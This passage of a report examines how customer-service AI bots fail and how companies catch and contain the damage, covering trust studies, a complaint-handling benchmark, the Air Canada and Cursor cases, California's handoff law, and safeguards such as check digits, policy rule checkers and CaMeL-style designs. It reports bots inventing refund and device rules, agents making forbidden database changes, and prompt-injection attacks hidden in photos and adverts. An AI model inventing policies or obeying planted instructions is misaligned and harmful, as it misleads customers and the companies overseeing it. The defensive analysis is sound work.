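People who perceived more errors rated the service lower. The second experiment linked the lower ratings to frustration that the bot had made useful information harder to get, and to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, in this case that the bot is reliable and that it has just been wrong. The human agent eased the frustration but had no significant effect on the dissonance. A human agent may therefore solve the customer's problem without giving the customer a reason to trust the bot next time.

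That conclusion is tentative. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the human agent had no effect on dissonance. The researchers also controlled the level of error but only measured participants' feelings, so the experiment can't show that the feelings caused the low ratings. And the participants were reacting to a scenario, not trying to get their own money back.

A bot can also try to repair the damage itself. *The Effects of Chatbot Recovery Strategies and Anthropomorphic Image Type* (Wang, Xu and Wu, 2026) compared an emotional approach, in which the bot apologises and sympathises, with an informational one, in which it explains the cause and offers a solution. In two experiments, with 162 and 350 university students, the emotional approach worked better for a bot with a warm image, and the informational approach worked better for one with a competent image.

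Time pressure changed these results, and earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite suggests that sympathy can backfire when a customer is in a hurry. But Wang's team measured satisfaction with the recovery, not trust in the bot's next answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a bot should take the blame for a failure. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites evidence that accepting responsibility preserves trust better than blaming something else. It also cites Kim and Song, who found that this was true of human-like agents, but that machine-like agents preserved trust better by blaming outside causes. Blaming outside causes also worked better in Bai and Chen's experiment with a navigation robot, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025).

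A service bot's explanation has to be true as well as effective. If the bot misread the label and blames the courier, it has told the customer another falsehood, which may end up in the case notes. Even a good explanation may not fully restore trust. *When Robots Say No* also describes research by Esterwood and Robert on robots that made several mistakes, in which attempts to repair trust didn't return it to its original level.

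### Whether the blame spreads

One bot's mistake may damage trust in other bots. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research on "algorithmic transference", which found that an AI's failure affected people's opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected their opinions of other people, possibly because people see AIs as all alike. A customer misled by a shop's bot might distrust her bank's bot too, and the bank could do little about it.

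Customers may also blame the company for its bot's failures. *Robot or human?*, a study of service robots, cites evidence that customers tend to hold the firm responsible when a robot fails. But in the study's own results, such a failure had no significant effect on customers' intention to switch to human service. Customers may expect machines to fail occasionally and make allowances. A mistake therefore doesn't necessarily drive customers away, although a bot that loses a refund causes a much bigger problem than a robot that brings the wrong meal.

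### How well models handle complaints

A complaint gives the company a chance to keep the customer, and it may also be the first sign of an error in the company's records. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built ServiceBench, a test of how well models handle complaints. Its 2,500 scenarios, developed from public complaints to companies on the social network X, cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services.

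The simulated customer reveals its story gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up. GPT-5 then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on how it treated the customer, how it ran the process and how well the remedy suited the problem. The results for shops follow, with goodwill payments presumably in US dollars.

| Model | Treatment | Process | Remedy | Customers who gave up | Average goodwill offered |
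|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 4.02 | 2.7% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.59 | 3.39 | 4.06 | 13.9% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.17 | 3.11 | 3.63 | 5.7% | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.84 | 2.68 | 3.55 | 21.7% | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.62 | 2.55 | 3.38 | 41.4% | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.48 | 3.13 | 18.0% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.91 | 48.2% | 29.7 |

Every model did better at choosing a remedy than at treating the customer well or running the process. Qwen3-32B offered the most goodwill but came third, so spending more didn't guarantee a better score. A customer's agreement also doesn't mean that the agent handled the complaint well. Llama reached an agreement in 82% of the shop cases and DeepSeek in 86%, but Llama's overall score was one point lower.

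Agents often offered money before the customer had fully explained the problem. Qwen3-32B offered money in its opening turn in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of her story. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of conversations and DeepSeek in 31%.

This habit could hide a cascading failure. If the customer with the broken kettle complains that her refund is missing and the bot immediately offers her a $20 credit, she may accept it and leave. The bot would never detect that it had refunded order 4818, and the stranger's account would stay wrong.

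When Ng and colleagues gave the agents the whole story at the start, their scores improved on all three measures. Most models also offered more for serious failures than for minor ones. Both results suggest the agents can judge a complaint reasonably well but don't ask enough questions.

Written instructions for handling complaints also helped, raising GPT-5's overall score from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek's from 3.50 to 3.90. Adding examples of past cases to those instructions removed most of the benefit. The researchers suspect the models had difficulty reconciling the examples with the general rules.

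Training had a large effect on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek in the same test, and its average goodwill offer fell from 86 to 45. Its remedies were still less suitable than those of the other two models. Some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy this particular simulated customer, because the training examples came from the same kind of simulation.

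GPT-5 scored its own conversations as well as the other agents', though the researchers also tried three other judges and compared the scores with human ratings. They didn't test human agents, so the scores can't show whether a company's staff would do better. The AI agents also couldn't use a company's records or tools, so a high score shows that an agent can discuss a complaint well, but not that it can find and correct a wrong entry.

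### Air Canada's invented refund rule

The two best-known cases of a support bot inventing a rule both involved text-only bots. The first began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family.

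According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for the bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel.

Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto for CA$794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for CA$845.38. On the first day, Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the discounted fare would be about $380 each way. The call could have revealed the error, but there is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could claim the discounted fare later.

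Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the bot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. But the two sides couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

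The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to treating the bot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The bot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

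The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another or to check them against each other. Rivers rejected a third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, because Air Canada didn't provide a copy of them.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two $10 errors. The decision adds the two fares up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and it adds $10 too much to the discounted price of the outbound flight.

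PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling by claiming that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems say. The tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges, and it isn't clear that the bot used AI, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes.

But the uncertainty about the technology makes the reasoning easier to apply to other bots. Rivers said it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. By the same logic, a company would be responsible for a misleading answer that its bot gave over the phone or based on a customer's photo. Proving what the bot said could be harder, though, because Moffatt had a screenshot, while a caller may have to rely on the company's own recording.

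The decision also leaves open questions about bots that can act. It concerned false information that led a customer to spend money. It didn't address what happens when a bot refunds a stranger, or when it announces an action it never took and the customer loses nothing by believing it.

### Cursor's invented device limit

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant, noticed that it logged them out when they switched devices. One of them contacted support and received an email from a bot called "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but the company had no such rule.

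The invented rule was probably more convincing because it explained the logouts users were experiencing. The news spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that others complained about the lack of transparency. Cofounder Michael Truell eventually wrote on Reddit that a support bot had given an incorrect answer, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug that caused the logouts.

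The two trust problems were connected in this case, since some customers wanted to leave because they believed the bot. There is no reliable count of how many left, or of how many would have left because of the logouts alone.

In Moffatt's case, a false rule affected one customer's purchases. Cursor's bot sent an email to one user, but people who had never contacted support then made decisions based on it. Fixing the bot wouldn't have informed them, so the company had to publicly correct what the email said. A voice bot could cause the same problem if a caller posted a recording of its answer.

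### How companies have responded

Some companies have responded to failures by withdrawing their bots, at least temporarily. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers had shut one down or rolled it back. The main causes were exposure of customers' personal data (cited by 31% of respondents), hallucination (22%), and the lack of an adequate audit trail (16%).

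The survey is weak evidence of how often bots fail. A rollback could mean briefly restoring an earlier version or closing the service permanently, and an organisation with one rollback counts the same as one with ten. The 74% is also ambiguous, because Sinch sometimes describes it as a share of all organisations and sometimes as a share of those that had deployed an agent. The figure depends partly on who was asked, at 77% among technical leaders and 69% among business leaders. It also ranged from 63% in North America to 83% in the Asia-Pacific region.

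Sinch also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells communications infrastructure and concludes that companies need better infrastructure. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in AI deployment. But confidence is a poor measure of success, because Sinch itself says that confident companies don't have fewer failures.

The rollback rate was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, published by ITPro, quotes Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, as saying that these companies "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, because a company that never checks its bot's promises against its records won't find many false ones. But these companies may also have built strong safeguards because they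 had already suffered failures, or they may run more bots and so have more chances to withdraw one. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Few of the companies seem to be giving up on AI, since 98% of respondents said they were investing more in it. Others are insuring themselves against its mistakes. In May 2025, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began offering a policy through the startup Armilla that covers court claims from customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product, according to PYMNTS.

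### California's rule on reaching a person

California will require large companies to give customers a way to reach a person instead of a bot. The governor approved the requirement, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), argued that automated systems struggle with cases that need judgment, flexibility or empathy, and that the resulting delays can keep people from essential services.

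The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. They may not claim that a customer-service chatbot is human, and they must disclose that it isn't if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

During regular business hours, they must also let customers ask for a person through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

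- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will contact her.

It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals are exempt for most communications about care and billing, even though Zbur's office gave access to health care as one of the reasons for the bill.

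Only a public prosecutor can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A customer can't sue under it but keeps any rights she has under other laws. Companies can meet the good-faith requirement by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, which gives them considerable room to argue that they met it.

CalChamber (2026), a business group, had asked lawmakers to clarify whether callbacks and appointments would count under an earlier version of the bill, and whether the company had to provide someone qualified to resolve the problem. The final text allows appointments. It defines a customer-service agent as a person who provides service or support, but doesn't require that person to have the authority or information to fix the mistake. If the person sees only the bot's summary of the case, the handoff may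 do little good.

The rule would probably have made little difference in the two cases where bots invented rules. Cursor's annual revenue was about $100 million, well below the threshold, and its bot answered by email. Moffatt reached a person on the same day the bot answered, but still booked the second flight under the wrong rule.

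## Catching an error before the agent acts on it

Once the bot has misread a digit and refunded order 4818, somebody has to recover the money, even if the customer reaches a person within 15 minutes. Before the refund, the error is only in the bot's memory, and the company can check the number as soon as the bot reads it and again each time the bot is about to use it.

### Check digits and look-ups

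The test that needs the least computing power doesn't use a model. The company adds a check digit to each order number, calculated from the other digits, so that a misreading usually produces an invalid number. Payment cards use the Luhn formula to calculate this digit. Working from right to left, a program doubles the last digit of the original number and every second digit after that. If doubling gives a two-digit result, it adds those two digits together. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double and chooses the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten.

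For order 4813, the 3 becomes 6, the 1 stays, the 8 becomes 16 and then 7, and the 4 stays:

6 + 1 + 7 + 4 = 18

The check digit is therefore 2, and the full number on the label is 48132. If glare turns the 3 into an 8, the total including the check digit is 21, so the bot rejects the number and asks for another photo. The formula catches every misreading of a single digit. If two digits are wrong, about one misreading in nine gets through. The formula also accepts a number read correctly from the wrong label, such as an old one on a reused box.

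Next, the bot looks up the order number. If a company has assigned random ten-digit numbers to five million orders, a random misreading has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a real order.

A stricter look-up searches only the orders of the customer who has passed the identity check. It would reject 4818 because that order belongs to another customer. It adds almost no work to a search the bot has to make anyway. It fails if the misread number matches another of the customer's own orders, and it can't check new information, such as a change of address.

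### Stopping when the reader is unsure

Some image and speech recognition systems can assign a probability to each possible reading, such as 55% for an 8 and 40% for a 3. The bot can then ask for a new photo whenever the probability of the most likely reading is below a threshold.

Whether this works depends partly on calibration. A reader is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure this, testers sort the readings into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

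ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of readings in group b, N is the total number of readings, and the last term is the gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence. A score of zero means the two match in every group.

A confidence threshold is useful only if wrong readings tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A reader that gets 97% of labels right and reports 97% confidence for every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the bot pick out the bad readings.

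Suppose the bot misreads 300 of 10,000 labels, and its 500 least confident readings include 180 of those errors. If the bot asks those 500 customers for another photo, it catches 180 errors but misses the other 120, and it bothers 320 customers unnecessarily.

It is uncertain how well multimodal models' confidence tracks their errors on customers' photos. Accuracy tests don't measure this, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how confident they are when wrong. Asking a model to describe its doubts may not help much either, since the first summaries in the simulated companies usually misstated how certain the information was. A company would have to measure confidence against accuracy on its own customers' photos and repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

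Even an accurate model can misread a misleading photo with high confidence. If glare closes the gaps in a 3, the digit looks like an 8, and nothing in the picture shows that it isn't.

### A second reading, and why new evidence matters

A second model can read the original photo or recording without seeing the first model's answer. If the two readings match, the bot continues. Otherwise, it asks the customer or sends the case to an employee, since two readings alone can't show which is right.

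Suppose two models each misread 300 of 10,000 labels. Blurred labels are hard for both, so suppose they both misread 120 of the same labels, compared with about nine if their errors were independent. On 72 of those 120, they give the same wrong number. Comparing their answers then catches 228 of the first model's errors and misses 72. It also flags 180 labels that only the second model misread. The company pays for an extra model call on every photo and has to follow up about 4% of cases.

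In this example, the second model is 97% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the labels that matter for the check. A company that chose it for its overall accuracy would overestimate how many errors it could catch.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested two checks on agents that operate software through screenshots. One compared the model's reading of the screen with the page's code. The other asked a second, independent model whether that reading fitted the screenshot and the instruction. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one without the independent model, and 6.57 times as many with it.

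Both checks missed some deliberately deceptive adverts. The page's code exposed a fake cookie notice when it showed that the notice was inside an advert, but not when the advert could also change that part of the code. The advertiser had then influenced both the code and the screenshot, even though they were different kinds of evidence. Stricter checks produced more false alarms on ordinary tasks.

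A check is most useful when it relies on evidence that neither the first reader's mistake nor an attacker could have affected. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe a procedure for this, in which a component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, and a program then compares the two values. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't choose a false value that will pass. The stricter order look-up works in much the same way, because the list of the customer's orders doesn't depend on her photo.

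Asking another model "Is 4818 correct?" is a weaker check, because the question already contains the suspect number. Zhou and colleagues describe "echo validation", in which an agent restates its key instructions before acting. This may help the agent notice an instruction that someone has inserted, but restating a misread number provides no new evidence about the digit.

### Reading details back to the customer

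The customer knows what she bought, so she is a good source of independent evidence. Before paying, the bot can read the details back to her and wait for her to confirm or correct them.

A confirmation question is more useful when it mentions details the customer is likely to remember. Few people know their order numbers, so "Is that order 4818?" will probably get a yes even if it's the wrong order. The customer can check "Is that the white kettle you ordered on 3 March?" against her own memory. Better still, the bot can ask her for the date or the postcode and compare her answer with the order. She then can't agree without thinking, and the bot doesn't reveal a stranger's details if it has opened the wrong order.

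Each confirmation question adds at least one turn. On the phone, the bot may also mispronounce a code or mishear the correction, and some of the voice bots tested earlier fell silent after a simple "Yes, that's correct". Seip and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who get too many security prompts start approving them without looking. It therefore makes sense to save these questions for steps such as payments and address changes.

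The customer's approval also has to apply to what the bot does next. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a program that ties each approval to one action and one version of the company's data, and lets the bot use it only once. If the bot changes the amount after the customer agrees, or the order changes in the meantime, the bot has to ask again. The program keeps its own record of approvals, so a planted note that the customer has already agreed doesn't count.

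A read-back can't catch a mistake that the customer shares or a lie that she tells. It also offers little protection when the agent gets a company rule wrong, because the customer may not know the right one.

### Comparing the page before and after a click

A web agent can check its work after every click. For example, before it selects a white kettle, it records what should change, such as the colour in the order summary. It then compares the new page with that expectation. If the summary still lists a black kettle, the agent can try again, take another route or stop.

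Checking only that the page changed after an action is quick but unreliable, because a pop-up or a rotating advert also changes the page. Even a precise check can fail if the agent misreads the screenshot taken after the action in the same way as the one taken before it. Reading the page's code, for example to see which colour is selected, would help. For a purchase, the shop's order history is better evidence than a "thank you" message, which may appear before the shop has saved the order.

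Foerster and colleagues built this kind of checking into their agent's plans. One model describes the screen, and another checks whether the description meets a condition in the plan, such as a cookie notice being visible. The result determines which branch of the plan the agent follows. With the small model UI-TARS operating the screen, the agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 under a simpler planning method.

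The better method also included more advice on using software, so the checks don't account for the whole improvement. The method raised the number of tool calls in a plan from 20 to 41. The second model sees only the first model's description of the screenshot, so it can't correct a misreading.

Developers can look for missing checks before they release an agent. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that inspects an agent's code for the defects they had catalogued, including a failure to confirm that an action made progress. On 20 more agents, it found 76.8% of the defects, and 57.3% of its warnings were correct. Developers would have to sort through many false alarms, but only once per version, not on every click.

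### Testing a tool call against fixed rules

Just before a tool call runs, a program can compare it with the company's policy. Sankar and colleagues give their program the proposed call, the current database records and a log of earlier events. It lets the call through only if all of the following are true:

- at least one permission covers the call
- every requirement holds
- no prohibition applies
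- no rule failed because of missing or malformed data

In the kettle example, a permission might cover refunds to verified customers and require that the order belong to the customer, that it arrived within the last 30 days and that she has confirmed the amount. If the delivery date is missing, the program refuses the refund.

The program also logs an approved refund before sending it. If the connection then drops, the bot can't send the same refund again while it's unknown whether the first attempt went through.

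Researchers wrote 45 rules for the shop, airline and phone-company bots in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and tested five Qwen models. Without the rules, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks and made at least 33 forbidden changes to the database. With the rules, they made no forbidden changes but completed 68.9% of tasks. When the program also reported which rule the agent had broken, completion rose to 70.9%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without the rules.

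Of the 1,702 calls that the program blocked, 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 involved something that belonged to somebody else, which is the kind of error that sent the kettle refund to a stranger.

Zero forbidden changes is the expected result, because the program blocks exactly the calls that its rules forbid. A language model that checked the runs against the full written policy still found violations in 6.5% of them, down from 9.7% without the rules. The model can make mistakes, but its findings suggest that the rules left out part of the policy.

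A strict enough set of rules can also stop the agent from doing its job. In DTap's simulated workplaces, the program reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But in that test the agents were only allowed to read records, and they completed 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%.

The rules must be written carefully. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate written policies into rules in advance. One draft rule required the agent to verify the customer before using any tool, including the tools it needed for verification. A program that checked the drafts for such defects repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules.

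The finished rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, without reducing task success. Each decision took microseconds. But a program can't enforce a policy clause that its rules leave out. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline's policy into 16 rules that passed 32 of 33 tests. They failed the last because no rule barred customers from paying for flight changes with a travel certificate.

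A language model can also check each change. The verifier in *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the conversation to judge a proposed change and, if it blocks the change, tells the agent what to correct. It can check conditions that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a vague reply counted as consent. Yu and colleagues built their own version, which made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. A verifier that relies on the conversation may also accept a false claim in it, as the attacked evaluator did.

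Neither kind of check will stop an error that the policy permits. In a banking test, the NOMOS rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacks, however, the agent sent the attacker's payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. The rules also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

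Attackers who adapt have beaten many published defences meant to detect malicious content. The alternative is to limit what such content can do if it goes undetected.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program that sets out the actions. The reader processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but it can't call tools and can only return data for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks those labels against security rules before making a tool call.

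For the broken kettle, the plan might be to read the order number from the photo, look up the order, assess the damage and refund the original card. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the photo to pay another account, it may mislead the model that reads the photo, but the plan has no step for such a payment. The label on the order number also shows that it came from a photo, so a rule can require the customer to confirm it.

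These designs assume that the person making the request is trustworthy. That assumption fits a web agent working for a shopper better than it fits a service bot, whose customer may be the attacker. A company using such a bot would still need its own rules to limit what the bot can do at a customer's request.

The protection makes some tasks harder. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model set-ups. Those agents used text tools with known inputs and outputs. On a website, the planner would have to write its plan without knowing what the next page looks like.

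Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to screens by having the planner prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. They tried it on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent completed 28% of these on one attempt and 57% within five. The 57% figure is the one in the paper's abstract, but an agent that places real orders can't make five attempts and keep the best. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the protected agent, since the unprotected one might have failed some of these tasks on a second run.

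Later designs let the planner see part of the page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, adverts and other untrusted content with labelled blanks. The planner can still use the shop's menus and buttons. It can send the reader a question about a blank, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. This preserved task success on ten test websites and cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much as an unprotected agent. On a real code-hosting site, however, some tasks needed free text, which the user had to approve.

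*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a small program for each action before anything reads the untrusted content. The program can copy a review into a text field without showing it to the planner or to the model that finds the field on the screen. This closes a gap in the adapted CaMeL, whose reader looks at the whole page to decide where to click. When the researchers altered content on a forum page, that agent downvoted the wrong post in four of five runs, even though its plan was still to upvote the right one.

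Seip and colleagues go further by covering the whole screen and revealing only the parts that their rules identify as trusted. Their agent can use a covered value in an important action only after confirming it with an independent source. The results below are for ordinary tasks without attacks.

| Test and model | Unprotected agent | CaMeL adapted to screens | Newer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 website tasks, average of three models | 55.1% | 13.2% | 53.6% (Choudhary and colleagues) |
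| 36 computer tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% (Seip and colleagues) |
| 36 computer tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% (Seip and colleagues) |
| 99 tasks on ten websites, Qwen3.8-27B | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% (Seip and colleagues) |
| 99 tasks on ten websites, GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% (Seip and colleagues) |

The two newer designs offer different protection, which probably explains much of the gap between them. The design from Choudhary's team controls how the agent uses a value from the page but doesn't require the value to be correct. Seip's agent won't act on a value it can't verify. In a separate test, its rules also hid more than half of the trusted content.

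Secure-CUA took about three times as long as an unprotected agent, and Seip's agent used 4.2 times as many tokens even when it could reuse stored parts of its instructions. Choudhary and colleagues ran their main test without attacks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security depends on a proof and on people having labelled the untrusted content correctly. Seip and colleagues attacked their agent, and none of the attacks succeeded.

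### When the data itself is false

None of these designs guarantees that the reader's answer is correct. If glare makes the reader misread order number 4813 as 4818, it returns a valid number and the plan refunds the wrong order. If a seller describes a black kettle as white, the reader can return "white" in the format the planner requires.

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that even a yes-or-no answer can mislead an agent. An attacker might make one item look like the item the agent is searching for, so that the agent performs the intended action on the wrong item. They suggest asking about all the candidates and treating two positive answers as a warning. Their reader also assesses each review separately, so that one malicious review can't affect how it assesses the others. An attacker would then need to control many reviews to distort the overall assessment.

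Seip and colleagues tested 78 tasks in which the attacker supplied a false value of the right type, such as an email address that resembled a colleague's. Against an unprotected agent using GPT-5.6-Luna, 38.5% of these attacks succeeded. With protection, none did, and the agent completed 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% without it. For email addresses, the protected agent could compare the value with the user's contact book, which the attacker couldn't edit.

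The strongest models may need less of this help. In a smaller test of ten difficult attacks, Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten with only its usual safeguards and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two of the ten.

The agent has no independent source against which to check some facts. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition mentioned only in the seller's description. A customer's photo of a cracked kettle poses the same problem. The company can hold the refund until its warehouse has inspected the kettle, but that would also delay refunds for customers with genuine claims.

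## Limiting, undoing and tracing the damage after an action

Some wrong refunds will get past every check, so a company also has to decide how much a mistake can cost, how to reverse it, and how to find out where it began.

### Permissions and caps

A bot can do less damage if it has only the tools its job requires. A returns bot needs to refund an order to the card used to buy it, but it doesn't need to send money to a new account, change an address or delete a note. Removing those tools won't stop the refund on order 4818, but it keeps the same misreading from doing anything worse to the stranger's account. Permissions can also be temporary. For example, the payments agent could receive permission to refund one order and lose it when the case closes.

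A cap on payments per case limits the loss from a single mistake, and a cap per hour limits the total loss when a mistake repeats, such as when a new image reader confuses 3 and 8 on every label. The payment program should enforce both caps because agents may not, as happened when compensation was overpaid in the simulated company.

If the bot can pay out at most C dollars an hour, and the company takes D hours to notice a fault and stop it, then:

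largest loss = C × D

With a cap of $2,000 in any 60-minute period and a delay of six hours, the company can lose at most $12,000. Halving the cap or the delay halves that maximum. If the program's counter instead resets on the hour, a six-hour delay can overlap seven clock hours, and the company can lose $14,000.

The expected loss is usually far smaller than the cap allows. If the bot pays $1,500 in refunds in a typical hour and 3% of that goes to the wrong people, the company loses $270 in six hours. The cap limits losses in the rare case in which nearly every refund is wrong, so it can be set just above the refund total for the busiest normal hour. A lower cap would delay legitimate refunds in the weeks after Christmas.

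The company needs to cap the number of refunds as well as their dollar total, because many small refunds can create many false records without exceeding a dollar cap. At $20 per refund, a cap of $2,000 an hour allows false entries on 100 accounts in an hour, or 600 in six hours.

### Staged writes and circuit breakers

In a staged write, the bot saves the refund as pending, and a later step, such as an employee's approval or the end of a waiting period, commits it. Until then, the company can cancel the refund without having to get any money back. If every refund waits H hours, the largest loss falls to C × (D − H), or to zero if the wait is at least as long as the delay. In the example, a four-hour wait cuts the largest loss from $12,000 to $4,000.

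Delaying refunds helps only if something can reveal an error in the meantime, such as a program that checks each refund against the customer who requested it. Because delays make every customer wait, a company might hold only the larger refunds. The bot must then tell those customers that their refund is pending, not paid.

A circuit breaker is a program that stops a whole class of actions when too many go wrong. It might stop all refunds if ten of the last 200 were wrong, while the bot keeps answering questions and looking up orders. If 1% of refunds normally go wrong, the chance of ten errors in a given 200 is less than 1 in 10,000.

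Suppose a fault makes one refund in five wrong. The breaker would trip after about 50 refunds if the company learned of every error immediately, but after about 200 if it detected only a quarter of them. Complaints may take days to arrive, and a refund on the wrong order produces no error message. The breaker should therefore also count earlier signs of error, such as failed look-ups, disagreements between two image readers and customers correcting the details the bot reads back.

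A harmless burst of blurred photos could trip a sensitive circuit breaker and stop everyone's refunds, and an attacker could trigger this deliberately. After the breaker trips, the company can let a few refunds through under an employee's supervision before restoring the service.

### What the company can reverse

In automated planning, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the original state (*POLAR*, 2026). Few of a service bot's actions are reversible once they reach another person, but the company may still be able to compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one.

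| Action | Possible response | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pending refund | Cancel it | Nothing, if no other program has used it |
| Wrong order number in the bot's memory | Restore an earlier copy | Copies in other agents' memories |
| Refund paid to a stranger | Ask for the money back, or write it off | A financial loss or an annoyed customer |
| False note on an account | Add a correction | Decisions that relied on the note |
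| Email to the wrong person | Send an apology | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
| Disclosure of personal data | Warn the person affected | The disclosure itself |

Attaching a correction to the false note, rather than deleting the note, preserves a record of what happened. If a bot has already used the note to refuse the stranger's own claim, an employee will need to see it to understand the refusal. This approach works only if later bots retrieve the note and the correction together.

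*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and concludes that a local transaction or a log for replaying a run isn't enough when an action affects outside systems. For example, replaying a logged refund could pay the customer twice. To prevent that, the bot can give each request a permanent identifier. If the payment program has already completed a request with that identifier, it returns the old result and sends no more money.

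### How well agents undo their actions

In 1987, database researchers described the "saga", a method for undoing long transactions. A saga divides the transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to groups of agents. It keeps the inputs, outputs and context of each step so that it can reverse one operation or a whole workflow.

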